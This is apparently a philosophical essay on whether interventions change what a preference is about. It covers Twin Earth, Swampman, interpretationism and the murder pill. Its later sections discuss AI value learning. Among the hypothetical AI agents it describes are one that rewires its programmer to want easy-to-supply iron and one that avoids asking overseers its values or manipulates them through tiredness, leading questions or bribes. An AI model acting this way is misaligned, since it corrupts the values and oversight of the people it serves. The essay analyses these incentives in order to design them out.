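The slow-switching case adds a change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a version in which government agents secretly move Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. He never notices any change. At first, his word "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth. But he spends years drinking XYZ and talking to the locals about it, and externalists generally think that his word, and the thoughts he expresses with it, eventually come to be about XYZ.

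If this is right, the copper agent still wants copper on the day after the engineer swaps its detector's labels. Copper produced its A labels until then, so the agent is mistaken when it labels brass A, and its trip to the north warehouse is a sensible attempt to get what it wants. After many years among brass objects labelled A, it wants brass. The agent whose suppliers cheat it with the alloy drifts in the same way. The content changes some time after the intervention, and might never change if someone repairs the detector soon enough.

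It is hard to say when the change happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* names Jane Heal and Sanford Goldberg as two of the few philosophers who have examined the question at length. Heal suggests that particular samples, which a thinker remembers and can recognise again, set the standard for what counts as water, and that the switch happens when samples from the new surroundings have taken over this role. If so, an agent that remembers individual copper objects should keep its old content longer than one that has stored only a label. Goldberg proposes interpreting Oscar by his present surroundings unless there is a reason not to, such as that he has only just arrived or means to report a particular event from his past. For Goldberg, it also matters whether Oscar would disown the new interpretation if told about the move.

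Oscar might also keep his old concept and gain a second one. Heal considers what Oscar would mean by saying that he now drinks only water but years ago drank water with gin. If we assume that "water" means the same thing both times, we could start from the liquid he now drinks and conclude that he is misdescribing his past, or equally start from the memory and conclude that he is misdescribing his present. Heal thinks the better choice may depend on our purposes. If so, there may be no single answer to whether Oscar wants what he used to want.

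He also can't find out by introspection. Paul Boghossian turned this into an argument against self-knowledge, which can be applied to a desire. On Earth, Oscar seems to know that he wants water. If he forgets nothing, he later knows whatever he knew then. He forgets nothing, but after the switch he doesn't know that he wanted water, because he no longer has any thoughts about water. Therefore, he didn't know it on Earth either. Some philosophers deny the assumption about memory, and it does seem doubtful, since Oscar could lose knowledge by losing the concept it requires.

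Burge defended a limited kind of self-knowledge. The judgement "I am now thinking that water is wet" makes itself true, because it includes the thought it reports. This is little help with preferences, since judging that one wants tea does not make it true. Even perfect knowledge of a present desire would leave open whether last year's desire had the same content. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* calls this missing knowledge "comparative content" knowledge, and considers the claim that if unnoticed switches are common, lacking it undermines knowledge of content in general.

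On a causal-history account, a preference can keep its content after the agent loses much of her knowledge about its object. Putnam could think about elms while knowing almost nothing that distinguished them from beeches. So a patient with semantic dementia who says she would like to hear a violin, but can no longer say what a violin is, might still want to hear one. But the patient in Burge's example was generally competent with the word "arthritis", and it is unclear how much competence a person can lose before her words stop expressing the old desire. If the disease destroys the representation itself, nothing remains that could have that content.

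### Partial reference

Some externalists think that after the move it may be indeterminate which concept Oscar expresses by "water". Hartry Field developed a related idea for scientific terms in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), with the example of "mass" as physicists used the word before Einstein. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the idea this way: there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and we should say that it partially refers to both.

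Relativity theory has two quantities that could claim the old name. An object's proper mass is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass increases with speed:

relativistic mass = proper mass ÷ √(1 − (speed ÷ speed of light)²)

At 60 per cent of the speed of light, an object's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its proper mass. At everyday speeds the two are practically equal, and *Meaning spaces* notes that one can measure Newtonian and Einsteinian mass in the same way only at low speeds. Newtonians held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. They also held that an object's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true of proper mass, so neither quantity fits everything they believed. Field's solution is to count a sentence from the old theory as true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither if the readings disagree.

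A preference can be partly preserved in the same way. Imagine an engineer trained in Newtonian physics who wants a space probe to have as little mass as possible. She has three options.

| Probe | Speed | Proper mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 per cent of light speed | 10 kg | 12.5 kg |
| Y | At rest | 11 kg | 11 kg |
| Z | At rest | 20 kg | 20 kg |

If "mass" means proper mass, her order is X, Y, Z. If it means relativistic mass, her order is Y, X, Z. Both readings rank X and Y above Z, so those two preferences still hold after the change of theory. Her old preference does not determine a ranking between X and Y.

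In general, suppose the old term could equally well have any of one or more contents. Her preference for one outcome over another survives if it holds under all of them. The surviving preferences are transitive because her ranking under each content is transitive. They may be incomplete, in which case no single utility function can represent them. The same would be true of the copper agent if "copper object" could equally mean a lump or an atom. It would still prefer six 10-gram rings to five, but it would have no settled preference between six rings and a one-kilogram bar.

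It is unclear how often this happens. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) argues that theoretical definitions are imprecise, but that this does not normally make reference indeterminate. A term might also refer to nothing in the new theory, which would leave no contents to compare. Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that if a term refers to whatever fits its users' description, it is hard to see how it could keep its reference when they revise that description. Causal theories explain this more easily, but critics say they make reference so easy that they can't account for terms that fail to refer. A causal theorist may therefore be too quick to conclude that an old preference has survived.

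### Function and the Swampman

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske base content on function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive, and a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has this function. Similarly, a belief-like state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and a desire is about whatever it has the function of bringing about. Evolution or learning supplies the function in an animal, and a designer can supply it in an artefact. Dretske held that when an intention to drink water makes someone raise a glass, the intention's content helps explain how that brain state came to have the function of moving the arm.

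This makes mistakes easy to explain. If a saboteur swaps the labels in the copper agent's detector, A still has the function of marking copper. The agent still wants copper but has a fault, and this could remain true for a century. If its owner instead makes the same edit because she now needs brass, A acquires the function of marking brass, and the agent immediately wants brass. Two physically identical agents could therefore want different things because of why someone made the edit. This may seem strange, but it is less strange for artefacts in general, since a bent fork can be a broken fork or a working hook depending on why it was bent.

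In the alloy case, the agent still wants copper until its owner or some process of selection starts keeping the agent in use because of the alloy. Like a diseased heart, the patient's damaged concept of a violin works badly, but it is still a concept of a violin.

Davidson's Swampman is a problem for both historical and functional accounts of content. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that the replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place" (quoted in Millikan's *On Swampkinds*), and he did not see how it could have any thoughts.

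If Davidson's replica has no thoughts, it has no desires either. It could walk to a café, order tea and drink it with every sign of pleasure, without having wanted tea. An account based on function leads to the same conclusion, because no evolution, learning or design produced the replica's inner states. On an internal-role account, by contrast, the replica wants whatever Davidson wanted, at least where the desire isn't about a particular person or place.

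Someone who thinks that content depends on history can reply that the replica would start to acquire thoughts as soon as it began to interact with things. That would explain how it could have thoughts by its second week, but not how it could have any in its first minute. I find it fairly easy to accept that the replica has no beliefs about Davidson's friends, whom it has never met.

It is much harder to accept that the creature would not want the pain to stop if the lightning left it with a burnt hand. The example therefore seems to count more heavily against a historical account of simple desires than against one of beliefs.

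Unlike the lightning strike, most interventions on real minds connect the new states to the old ones. If surgeons rebuilt a brain from a scan, or an engineer restored a program from a backup, the copying process would give the new states a history, and a theorist could argue that the copy had inherited the original's functions.

### Best interpretation

Interpretationists, including Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation would assign to it. Davidson imagines two people with unrelated languages who have to learn to communicate without help. The listener's only evidence is the speaker's sounds and the events around them, including what each of them does. To get started, the listener has to presume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, which philosophers call the principle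 of charity.

Interpreters assign beliefs and desires together, because neither can explain an action without the other. Nora's walk to the café is evidence that she wants tea only if she thinks the café might have some. Davidson also accepted Putnam's conclusion that meanings are not in the head, and reasoned that beliefs and desires are not either. His interpreters learn people's histories as well as watching what they do, so he could consistently deny that the Swampman has thoughts. An interpreter who considered only present behaviour and dispositions would assign the replica the same general desires that Davidson had.

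Just after the engineer swaps the detector's labels, the copper agent goes north, finds copper and leaves it there. The best interpretation is probably that it wants copper but has begun to confuse it with brass. After it has collected brass for years, this interpretation implies that it has been wrong every day, while interpreting it as wanting brass implies that it has been succeeding. At some point the second interpretation becomes the better one. If the engineer also swaps the labels in its memory, an interpreter who sees only behaviour has no reason to distinguish it from an agent with swapped utilities. In the alloy case, the best interpretation depends on whether the interpreter gives more weight to the agent's early years with copper or to its later ones with the alloy. An interpreter will assign fewer or less specific desires to a person who has lost a concept.

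### Why behaviour does not single out preferences

All this assumes that one interpretation is better than the others. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a mathematical reason to doubt this. It describes an agent by a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and confusion. The agent's policy π specifies what it would do in every state. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

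Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. So even an observer who knew everything Nora would ever do could not rule out any hypothesis about what she wants without assuming something about how she plans.

One would expect simplicity to help, since scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three absurd pairs, all of which fit Nora's behaviour perfectly:

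- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She has the negative of that reward function, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three absurd pairs are simple. The shortest program for any compatible pair can produce Nora's policy with one added instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into any of the absurd pairs, so the program for each is at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest compatible pair. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair also takes very little code. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). So the hypothesis that Nora likes tea and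 is fairly good at getting it is about as simple as the hypothesis that she hates tea and is equally bad at avoiding it.

These results depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language with a very short code for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible description of a person has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

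The interpretation account holds that a preference is whatever the best interpretation assigns. If "best" means the simplest interpretation that fits the behaviour, then Nora may well want nothing. Davidson doubted that there could be a theory of reference, and an interpretationist might reply that several interpretations can be equally good, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally good scales for temperature. But the choice of interpretation affects how people treat Nora, since a friend who thinks she likes tea will bring her some and a friend who thinks she hates it will not. Keeping only the preferences that all admissible interpretations share doesn't help either. If every reward function is admissible, there are no two outcomes that they all rank the same way, so no preference survives.

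The theorem also applies to mind-altering interventions, although Armstrong and Mindermann do not put it in these terms. However an intervention changes an agent's behaviour, some planner makes the new behaviour compatible with the old reward function. We can therefore always say that the intervention changed only the agent's competence, not its preferences. For example, we could say that the medicine that made tea taste foul to Nora left her wanting tea but made her very bad at getting it.

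Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the choice narrows once we make further assumptions about the agent. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Behaviour and simplicity can't produce this agreement, so people must share other assumptions, which the paper calls normative assumptions. One is the principle of charity, which excludes the perverse Nora who hates tea but not the Nora who wants to do exactly what she does, because that Nora is perfectly rational. To exclude her, an interpreter needs an assumption about which desires are reasonable for a person to have. Lewis's version of the account includes such an assumption, since he asks for desires that make sense given the person's life.

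This reply seems right, but it makes content depend partly on the interpreter's standards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals revise their own judgements of what is rational. An interpreter could also look inside the agent, which the theorem doesn't cover. The copper agent's program has a list of utilities separate from its detector, which is a good reason to say that a detector edit didn't change its utilities. But someone who relies on the list is no longer judging by behaviour, and is using part of the internal-role account.

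### The accounts compared

| Account | Detector's labels swapped | Concept lost | Alloy replaces copper | Duplicate with no history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal role | Depends on which links count; with memory swapped too, a change of ranking | Content fades as links disappear | No change | Has the original's general desires |
| Causal history | Copper at first, brass after long use | Content may survive if the representation does | Copper at first, the alloy later | No desires at first |
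| Function | Copper after sabotage, brass after a deliberate redesign | Old content, faulty concept | Copper, until the label gains a new function | No desires until it learns |
| Best interpretation | Copper at first, then brass; brass at once if memory is swapped too | Fewer or less specific desires | Depends on the weight given to history | Depends on whether history counts |

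## Tying a preference to the mind as it was before the change

Each account of content leaves some cases unsettled, so someone who expects an intervention might try to protect a preference by choosing its wording beforehand. A will that leaves money to "my grandchildren living on the day I sign this" refers to the same people however the family changes later, while one that says "my grandchildren living when I die" may end up referring to different people. Similarly, a person can ask for what she wants now, whatever she may come to want later. Philosophers disagree about whether words such as "good" already work like the first will. Vladimir Nesov proposed, more radically, defining a preference by the agent's program, without reference to the outside world.

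### A machine told to "Do what I want"

Yudkowsky puts numbers on his example of a machine that has the instruction "Do what I want". The programmer weakly desires X, which is hard to obtain, and Y is something plentiful, such as iron atoms. The machine assigns these utilities to four possible outcomes:

| What the programmer desires | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | +20 |
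| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | +60 |

The figures fit a rule that multiplies the quantity of the desired thing by 1 for a weak desire and by 2 for a strong one. If the machine leaves the programmer alone, it can reach a utility of 20 at best. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of producing X, its expected utility is 10. It can get close to 60 by making him strongly desire iron and then making iron, so a machine that maximises expected utility will alter him.

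The obvious fixes fail. Suppose the machine ignores the strength of the desire and counts success as 1 and failure as 0. It still gains by making the programmer want whatever it can supply most reliably, because a 99 per cent chance of iron scores higher than a 50 per cent chance of X. If its designers forbid it to modify him at all, it can't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If they forbid only certain methods, it has a reason to look for others. Yudkowsky concludes that the machine judges outcomes in the wrong way. People do not think a future is good merely because it will contain something their brains will then want. If they did, they would welcome an offer to make them want something easy to get.

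Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first calculates 2 + 3, while the second calculates what it will itself display when someone presses those keys. Whatever the second displays is correct by definition, even if a faulty circuit makes it display 7. The same fault would make the first calculator wrong. In his view, people resemble the first calculator and the machine resembles the second.

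Now suppose that the first calculator is intelligent enough to build a machine to answer its question, but it can't read its own circuits and the question is too complicated to print out. It would have to build a machine that finds the question already in those circuits. If it just rewarded the machine whenever the calculator asked a question and the machine answered it, the machine could rewire the calculator to ask something easy, which is what it would do to the second calculator.

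One commenter doubted that people resemble the first calculator. Some people study ascetic philosophies to want less, and many would probably accept a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. But someone who takes the juice pill already wants to be healthy and to enjoy her drinks, and the pill helps with both. She would presumably refuse a pill that made her crave gravel, even though gravel is cheaper than juice.

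### Satisfying people by changing what they want

Changing a person's preference is sometimes a reasonable way to satisfy her. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* examines preference utilitarianism, the theory that an act is morally good if and only if it maximises the overall satisfaction of preferences. We can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference so that the two match, and the theory is neutral between these methods. Changing the world usually seems right. If Ben is starving, we should give him food rather than try to make him want to die.

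Zinke gives two cases in which it seems right to change the preference. Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons won't improve. Her parents could encourage an interest in painting or sport, so that she forgets about pop music. Years later, Ann is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains, but he wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip, and they want to go together. They can't both be satisfied unless at least one of them comes to want something else.

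Ann might also have a higher-order preference that nobody tamper with her wish to be a pop star. Zinke replies that Ann's parents should change this preference first, so that changing the wish then violates nothing. This works only if a preference stops counting as soon as Ann no longer has it. If her earlier objection still counts, her parents violate it by removing it. Zinke grants one possible exception, a preference that nobody interfere with this very preference, though she thinks satisfying a person's other preferences could outweigh it.

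The same reasoning seems to imply a duty to plug everyone into what Zinke calls the preference adjustment machine. The machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives them the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If Ann plugs in and the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Plugging everyone in would produce as much satisfaction as possible, but a duty to do so seems wrong to Zinke, and probably to most people. She considers the principle that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. This would rule out the duty, but she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it, because the natural reasons for it concern people's autonomy or identity, and preference utilitarians value only satisfaction.

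Ann's two cases don't require that kind of theory, though. She presumably wants to be happy as well as famous, and she and Ben each want a honeymoon that the other will enjoy. They have these wants before anyone interferes, which gives them reasons for the changes. So someone who considers only people's present preferences could approve of both changes and still reject the adjustment machine, which most people would now prefer to avoid.

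### An agent with a reason not to ask

A similar incentive arises when an agent's own values depend on what people tell it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be correct, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. Before acting, it can ask which is correct, and it will fully adopt the answer.

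Let *C*(*u*) be the claim that utility function *u* is correct, *w* a possible world, and *e* the agent's evidence. The agent chooses the act *a* for which this sum is highest:

Σ over *w* of *P*(*w* | *e*, *a*) × [ Σ over *u* of *u*(*w*) × *P*(*C*(*u*) | *w*) ]

The agent judges each world by the utility functions that are likely to be correct in that world. If it asks, it has a 50 per cent chance of hearing "cake" and baking one cake, worth 1, and a 50 per cent chance of hearing "death" and causing three deaths, worth 3, so its expected utility is 2. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, its best option while uncertain, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses to ask.

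A small design error reverses this choice. Suppose the agent uses its present uncertainty to judge what it will do after hearing the answer. One cake then counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, less than the 1.5 for not asking.

The correct formula can also lead the agent to avoid the question. Suppose it has worked out that people will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still be uncertain and will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and would even give up some utility to do so. Armstrong notes that such an agent could also manipulate the people who answer, for example by asking them when they are tired, using leading questions, or bribing them. Yudkowsky's machine does something similar, but it changes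 people's desires instead of their answers.

The trouble arises because the agent can predict which way an act will move its values. A rational estimate of a settled fact doesn't allow this, since someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of something should be convinced already. Armstrong therefore considers a requirement that he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function *u* and act *a*:

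expected value of *P*(*C*(*u*)) after *a* = *P*(*C*(*u*)) now

An agent that meets this requirement can still learn. Asking may move the probability that cake is correct from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, as long as the average is still 0.5. But the requirement is slightly too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects people to tell it that the harder option is the moral one. On average, cake and death would still be equally likely to be correct, but the agent's expected utility would fall from 1.5 to 1, so it would avoid hearing the answer. The equation must therefore also hold given any particular fact, such as that cakes are easier. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets this stronger requirement.

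Together, these conditions mean that the agent can discover the correct values but not influence them. An answer it obtained through a bribe would be poor evidence about those values and could not change them.

Armstrong also describes a more direct way to remove the incentive, which is to compensate an agent when its utility function changes. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps its old utility function and 60 if it changes to a new one. When it changes, the design subtracts 60 and adds 10, so the agent expects 10 either way and has no motive to cause or prevent the change. But this does not protect the earlier preference, because after the change the agent maximises only the new utility function.

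### The murder pill

One way to protect the earlier preference is to define the goal by the mind as it is before the change. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site about AI and mathematics, suggests that people already use the word "right" this way. Someone considers taking a pill that would make her think it right to murder children in secret. It would be absurd for her to conclude that taking the pill will do no harm because the murders will be right once she has taken it.

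According to Arbital, "right" refers to a fixed answer for each person at each moment, namely the answer that her present way of deciding would give if she knew more and thought longer. How to work out that answer is a separate problem. Her present mind determines the answer, which stays the same across imagined situations in which her mind is different. The entry compares it to the number of apples on a table. If there are six apples, a pill that made her believe there were seven would not add one. A stronger pill might make her brain calculate something other than the number of apples, but there would still be six. Likewise, after taking the murder pill she would want something other than what is right.

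Philosophers call an expression rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "The number of people in this room" could have referred to nine or to ten, but "nine" always refers to nine. Let *V*(*m*, *o*) be the value that a mind *m* gives to an outcome *o*, let *m*₀ be the speaker's mind now, and let *m*ₒ be her mind in that outcome. "How good *o* is by my standards" then has two readings:

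flexible: *V*(*m*ₒ, *o*)

rigid: *V*(*m*₀, *o*)

On the flexible reading, Yudkowsky's machine has the utilities in the table. On the rigid reading, it uses the programmer's original weak desire for X in every row. If he strongly desires iron and gets 30 of it, the utility falls from +60 to 0. If he strongly desires iron but there are 20 of X, it rises from 0 to +20, so the machine now gains nothing by altering him. A commenter on the post proposed this repair, defining human values by what was true before the machine started running, and observed that it looks like the sort of patch Yudkowsky had said was impossible. It seems to succeed where the other patches fail because it changes how the machine judges outcomes, rather than just forbidding some ways of altering the programmer. However, the machine still has to find out what he originally wanted.

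The murder pill might be an example of the third kind of intervention, which changes what a preference is about. If the woman's way of deciding determines what she means by "right", she means something different by it after taking the pill. But a theorist who thinks content depends on other people's usage might disagree. Burge's patient meant by "arthritis" what his doctor meant, so his belief about it was false. Similarly, the woman might still mean by "right" what her parents and neighbours mean, and have acquired a false belief about it. The murders are wrong on either account, but the content of her thought has changed only on the first.

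The rigid reading also does not favour the woman's earlier mind over her later one, a limit that the apple example does not show. After she takes the pill, "what I want now" refers to her new preferences. She can then apply the rigid reading as strictly as before, conclude that the murders are right by her standards, and refuse an antidote because it would make her want the wrong things. The reading gives her a reason to refuse the pill beforehand, and it gives a machine with a record of her earlier mind a standard to follow afterwards. But it gives her later self no reason to change back.

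Tom McCabe raised the same problem for a whole population in the comments on the post. He imagined hostile powers reprogramming everyone, including the victims, to like murder, and asked whether a machine should use people's earlier values or their new ones. One commenter answered that it would use the earlier values, which might or might not lead it to reverse the reprogramming. Another said he would want the machine to change everyone back and wouldn't take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. McCabe replied that a time traveller from 1800 might dismiss modern arguments against slavery in the same way. This is a good objection to simply fixing people's values at one date, since that would stop good arguments, as well as pills, from changing them.

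### Whether "good" is rigid

Philosophers of value had already discussed the choice between the two readings for response-dependent definitions, which identify a property with a disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings under certain conditions. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) discusses a simple version, in which an act is wrong if it is disposed to make those beings disapprove of it. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) defines a value as anything of a suitable kind that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

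López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, explains the main terms of this definition. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes desires them without valuing them. The ideal conditions require people to imagine the thing as fully as they can. "We" means everyone who is disposed to value things as the speaker does. The definition then has two versions:

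- *x* is good if and only if we are disposed to value *x* under suitable conditions.
- *x* is good if and only if we, as we actually are, are disposed to value *x* under suitable conditions, as they actually are.

The first version is flexible and the second is rigid. The same things are actually good under both, but the two may differ about what is good in situations where people would value different things. López de Sa attributes the flexible version to Lewis and defends it himself.

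He tests the two versions on *The Simpsons*, which amuses us as we actually are. If everyone's sense of humour changed so much that it amused nobody, he thinks it would no longer be funny, so "funny" is flexible. He then makes a similar argument about "good", using a variation on Twin Earth. He supposes that he values a lie his friend Santi told him, then imagines a situation in which he has stricter principles and doesn't value it. His intuition is that the lie would not be good in that situation. He acknowledges that people often claim not to share this intuition.

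The murder pill seems to support the opposite conclusion, since few people would say that murder would be good if we all came to value it. Some evaluative words may be flexible and others rigid. If Nora came to dislike tea and love camomile, camomile would be the better drink for her, but if she came to love cruelty, that would not make it any better. The examples of *The Simpsons* and the lie might be closer to the tea case than to the cruelty case.

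López de Sa also argues that a rigid definition breaks a connection between value and motivation. He thinks it is necessarily true that if something is good, we would desire it under suitable conditions, leaving aside weakness of will. On the rigid definition, something could be good in a situation where the people, who resemble us except in what they value, wouldn't desire it under any such conditions. He regards this as a serious problem, because part of our idea of value is that values are things to pursue.

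McDowell replies that a defender of objective values need only claim that goodness motivates those who recognise it, so a situation in which we lack the capacity to recognise goodness is not a counterexample. This seems a good reply in the case of the murder pill, since we don't conclude that the children's lives lose their value when the pill-taker stops caring about them. But the reply requires us to say that she is blind to value, not just that she has different values, and she could say the same about us.

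It is unclear how much this debate matters in practice. Someone who thinks "good" is flexible has to say that murder would be good in a situation where everyone valued it, but she can still refuse the pill. She now wants the children to live, even in a situation where people would call their deaths good, and the content of this desire doesn't include the word "good". So the absurdity of taking the pill may show only that people choose by their present desires, not that "right" and "good" are rigid. The choice between the readings matters more for a machine with an instruction such as "do what is good by my standards", because the reading determines what it has been told to do.

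Making the definition rigid also doesn't address mistakes in a person's present values. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) gives the example of someone who cares about keeping their surroundings extremely clean but doubts that cleanliness is of great value. Lewis's definition seems to leave no room for this doubt if it persists under ideal conditions, since whatever we are disposed to value under those conditions is a value. Lewis thought that nobody had told a convincing story in which what is valuable differs from what we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. Svavarsdóttir thinks that a theological story might do so, and concludes that he has not successfully defended his definition as an analysis of the ordinary concept, though she suggests that it might be defended as a reform of that concept. The rigid version would face the same objection,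 because it too equates value with what we are disposed to value, using the disposition we actually have.

### Toby Ord's question about later changes

Yudkowsky tries to allow for mistakes about what one should do. Ord first summarised Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it makes the correct answer depend on what the speaker would do. He said that "I should do X" means that X answers a certain question, which a person could answer wrongly. The question's parts include "What will save my people?" and "How can we all have more fun?"

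Ord asked whether a later change of preferences shows a change of meaning or a mistake. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on whether the original outlook allows for the change. Ord tested this with an imaginary woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure. If she heard certain arguments, she would come to value everyone's pleasure equally, and no further argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether Mary's question is what maximises her own pleasure or what maximises everyone's total pleasure.

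Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern for her own pleasure and her readiness to respond to the arguments. He thought that the ordinary use of "should" takes this readiness into account, so when Mary says "should", she is probably referring to what maximises the total. If so, she is mistaken when she says, before hearing the arguments, that she should keep all her money. After hearing them, she changes her mind about the same question.

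Suppose Mary never hears the arguments, but a drug makes her value everyone's pleasure equally. By Yudkowsky's account of unwanted changes, something other than "should" now directs her actions. But the drug has brought Mary to the conclusion that already answered her original question. It seems more accurate to say that she now gives the right answer for a bad reason, at least if she is as open to argument as before. So it may matter only whether the new preference agrees with the answer to the original question, not whether a fact or a drug produced it. That would also explain why Yudkowsky said he would trust some artificial agents to give him drugs.

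This answer makes the rigid reading much less restrictive. The time traveller from 1800 could keep his original question and still change his mind about slavery, if that question includes openness to the relevant arguments. But the answer requires a way to decide which influences count as arguments. Ord asked whether it matters if Mary strongly opposes any change to her values, and Yudkowsky considered religious fundamentalists who insist that their values must never change. Yudkowsky said he would at least count responsiveness to factual arguments as valid for everyone, but admitted that this was his own moral judgement. In that case, the fundamentalist's question depends partly on Yudkowsky's standards, much as the interpretation of an irrational agent depends on the interpreter's standards.

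Yudkowsky thinks a person's starting point has to specify how her outlook may develop. If her final outlook decided which changes were legitimate, almost any outlook would count as right, because it would be judged by its own standard, as with the second calculator. Another commenter added that one has to know how to read the question from a brain, not just that the question is in there.

### Syntactic preference

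Nesov's proposal, which he discussed on LessWrong around 2010, was to read an agent's preference from its program. He wanted to avoid ontological crises, which he called "the ontology problem". Fixing a person's present wants does not prevent such a crisis, because a description of those wants still uses terms such as "friends" or "copper". Nesov called a preference that describes the outside world "semantic" and proposed replacing it with a "syntactic" preference, which depends only on the program.

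Roughly, two agents have the same syntactic preference if they agree on what should be done and thought in each state of the agent's mind. The state includes the agent's memories, beliefs and goals. Nesov would draw a strict boundary around the mind, even though people do some of their thinking with notebooks and other people. He compared the agent to a simulated spaceship whose preference concerns only what should happen on board in each state of the ship. The ship may contain maps and theories of an outer world, but the definition of the preference does not refer to that world.

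Nesov uses "preference" to mean what a person would want on reflection with unlimited computing power, rather than what she currently likes or believes she wants. Someone asked him whether a religious person with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up to have her body frozen for later revival. His definition allows this, because her preference already specifies what she should do if she stops believing in souls. He could therefore hold that a person's preference should never be modified and still allow her opinions to change.

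In the alloy case, the agent's program and its view of what should be done in each state stay the same, so its syntactic preference is unchanged under this definition. Swapping the detector's labels does alter the program. If the original agent would judge that the edited one should leave the brass alone, their preferences differ.

A participant in the discussion objected that, on this definition, all agents seem to share one preference. A person in exactly the same state of mind as an agent that wants only to make paperclips would want to make paperclips too, and the agent in her state of mind would want what she wants. The two therefore seem to agree about what to want in each state of mind, as would any other two agents.

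Nesov replied that the person and the paperclip-maker disagree about what the paperclip-maker should do in its own state. In his reply, each agent keeps its own standards when it judges the other's situation, whereas in the objection each agent would turn into the other before deciding what to do. Let *J*(*A*, *s*) be what agent *A* judges that an agent in state *s* should do. Then *A* and *B* have the same preference if *J*(*A*, *s*) = *J*(*B*, *s*) for every state *s*. If *s* is the state of a paperclip-maker that controls a steelworks, the person might judge that it should make hospital beds, while the paperclip-maker would judge that it should make paperclips. Nesov accepted a similar formula from the other participant as an informal explanation, and conceded that a technical statement would need more work.

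The reply distinguishes the two agents, but it may bring the ontology problem back. The person can't judge that the paperclip-maker should produce beds unless she knows that some part of its state stands for a steelworks. Without that interpretation, its state is only a string of symbols to her. The other participant raised a related worry, that people with crude ontologies would be judging what agents with accurate ones should do. Nesov answered that programs do not differ in ontology, because each program works only with its own computations. He expected comparing two preferences to be like checking whether two programs always have the same output, which is possible in special cases but not by any general procedure. But this doesn't explain how one program can judge another's state without interpreting it.

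Wei Dai objected on more practical grounds, asking whether there was even an outline of how to extract a syntactic preference from a program, and why this should be easier than writing down an ordinary semantic one. Nesov said his ideas were still too vague to share. He thought human preferences were too detailed for anyone to write down, and that the ontology problem would make the written version useless anyway. Dai suggested two other ways to deal with that problem. People seem to manage when their own picture of the world changes, so researchers could find out how and program a machine to do the same. Or researchers could find the true ontology, which Dai thought might consist of all mathematical structures, and translate human preferences into it. He admitted that this idea seemed very hard to make precise, but said he had even fewer ideas about how to extract the syntactic preference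 of an arbitrary program.

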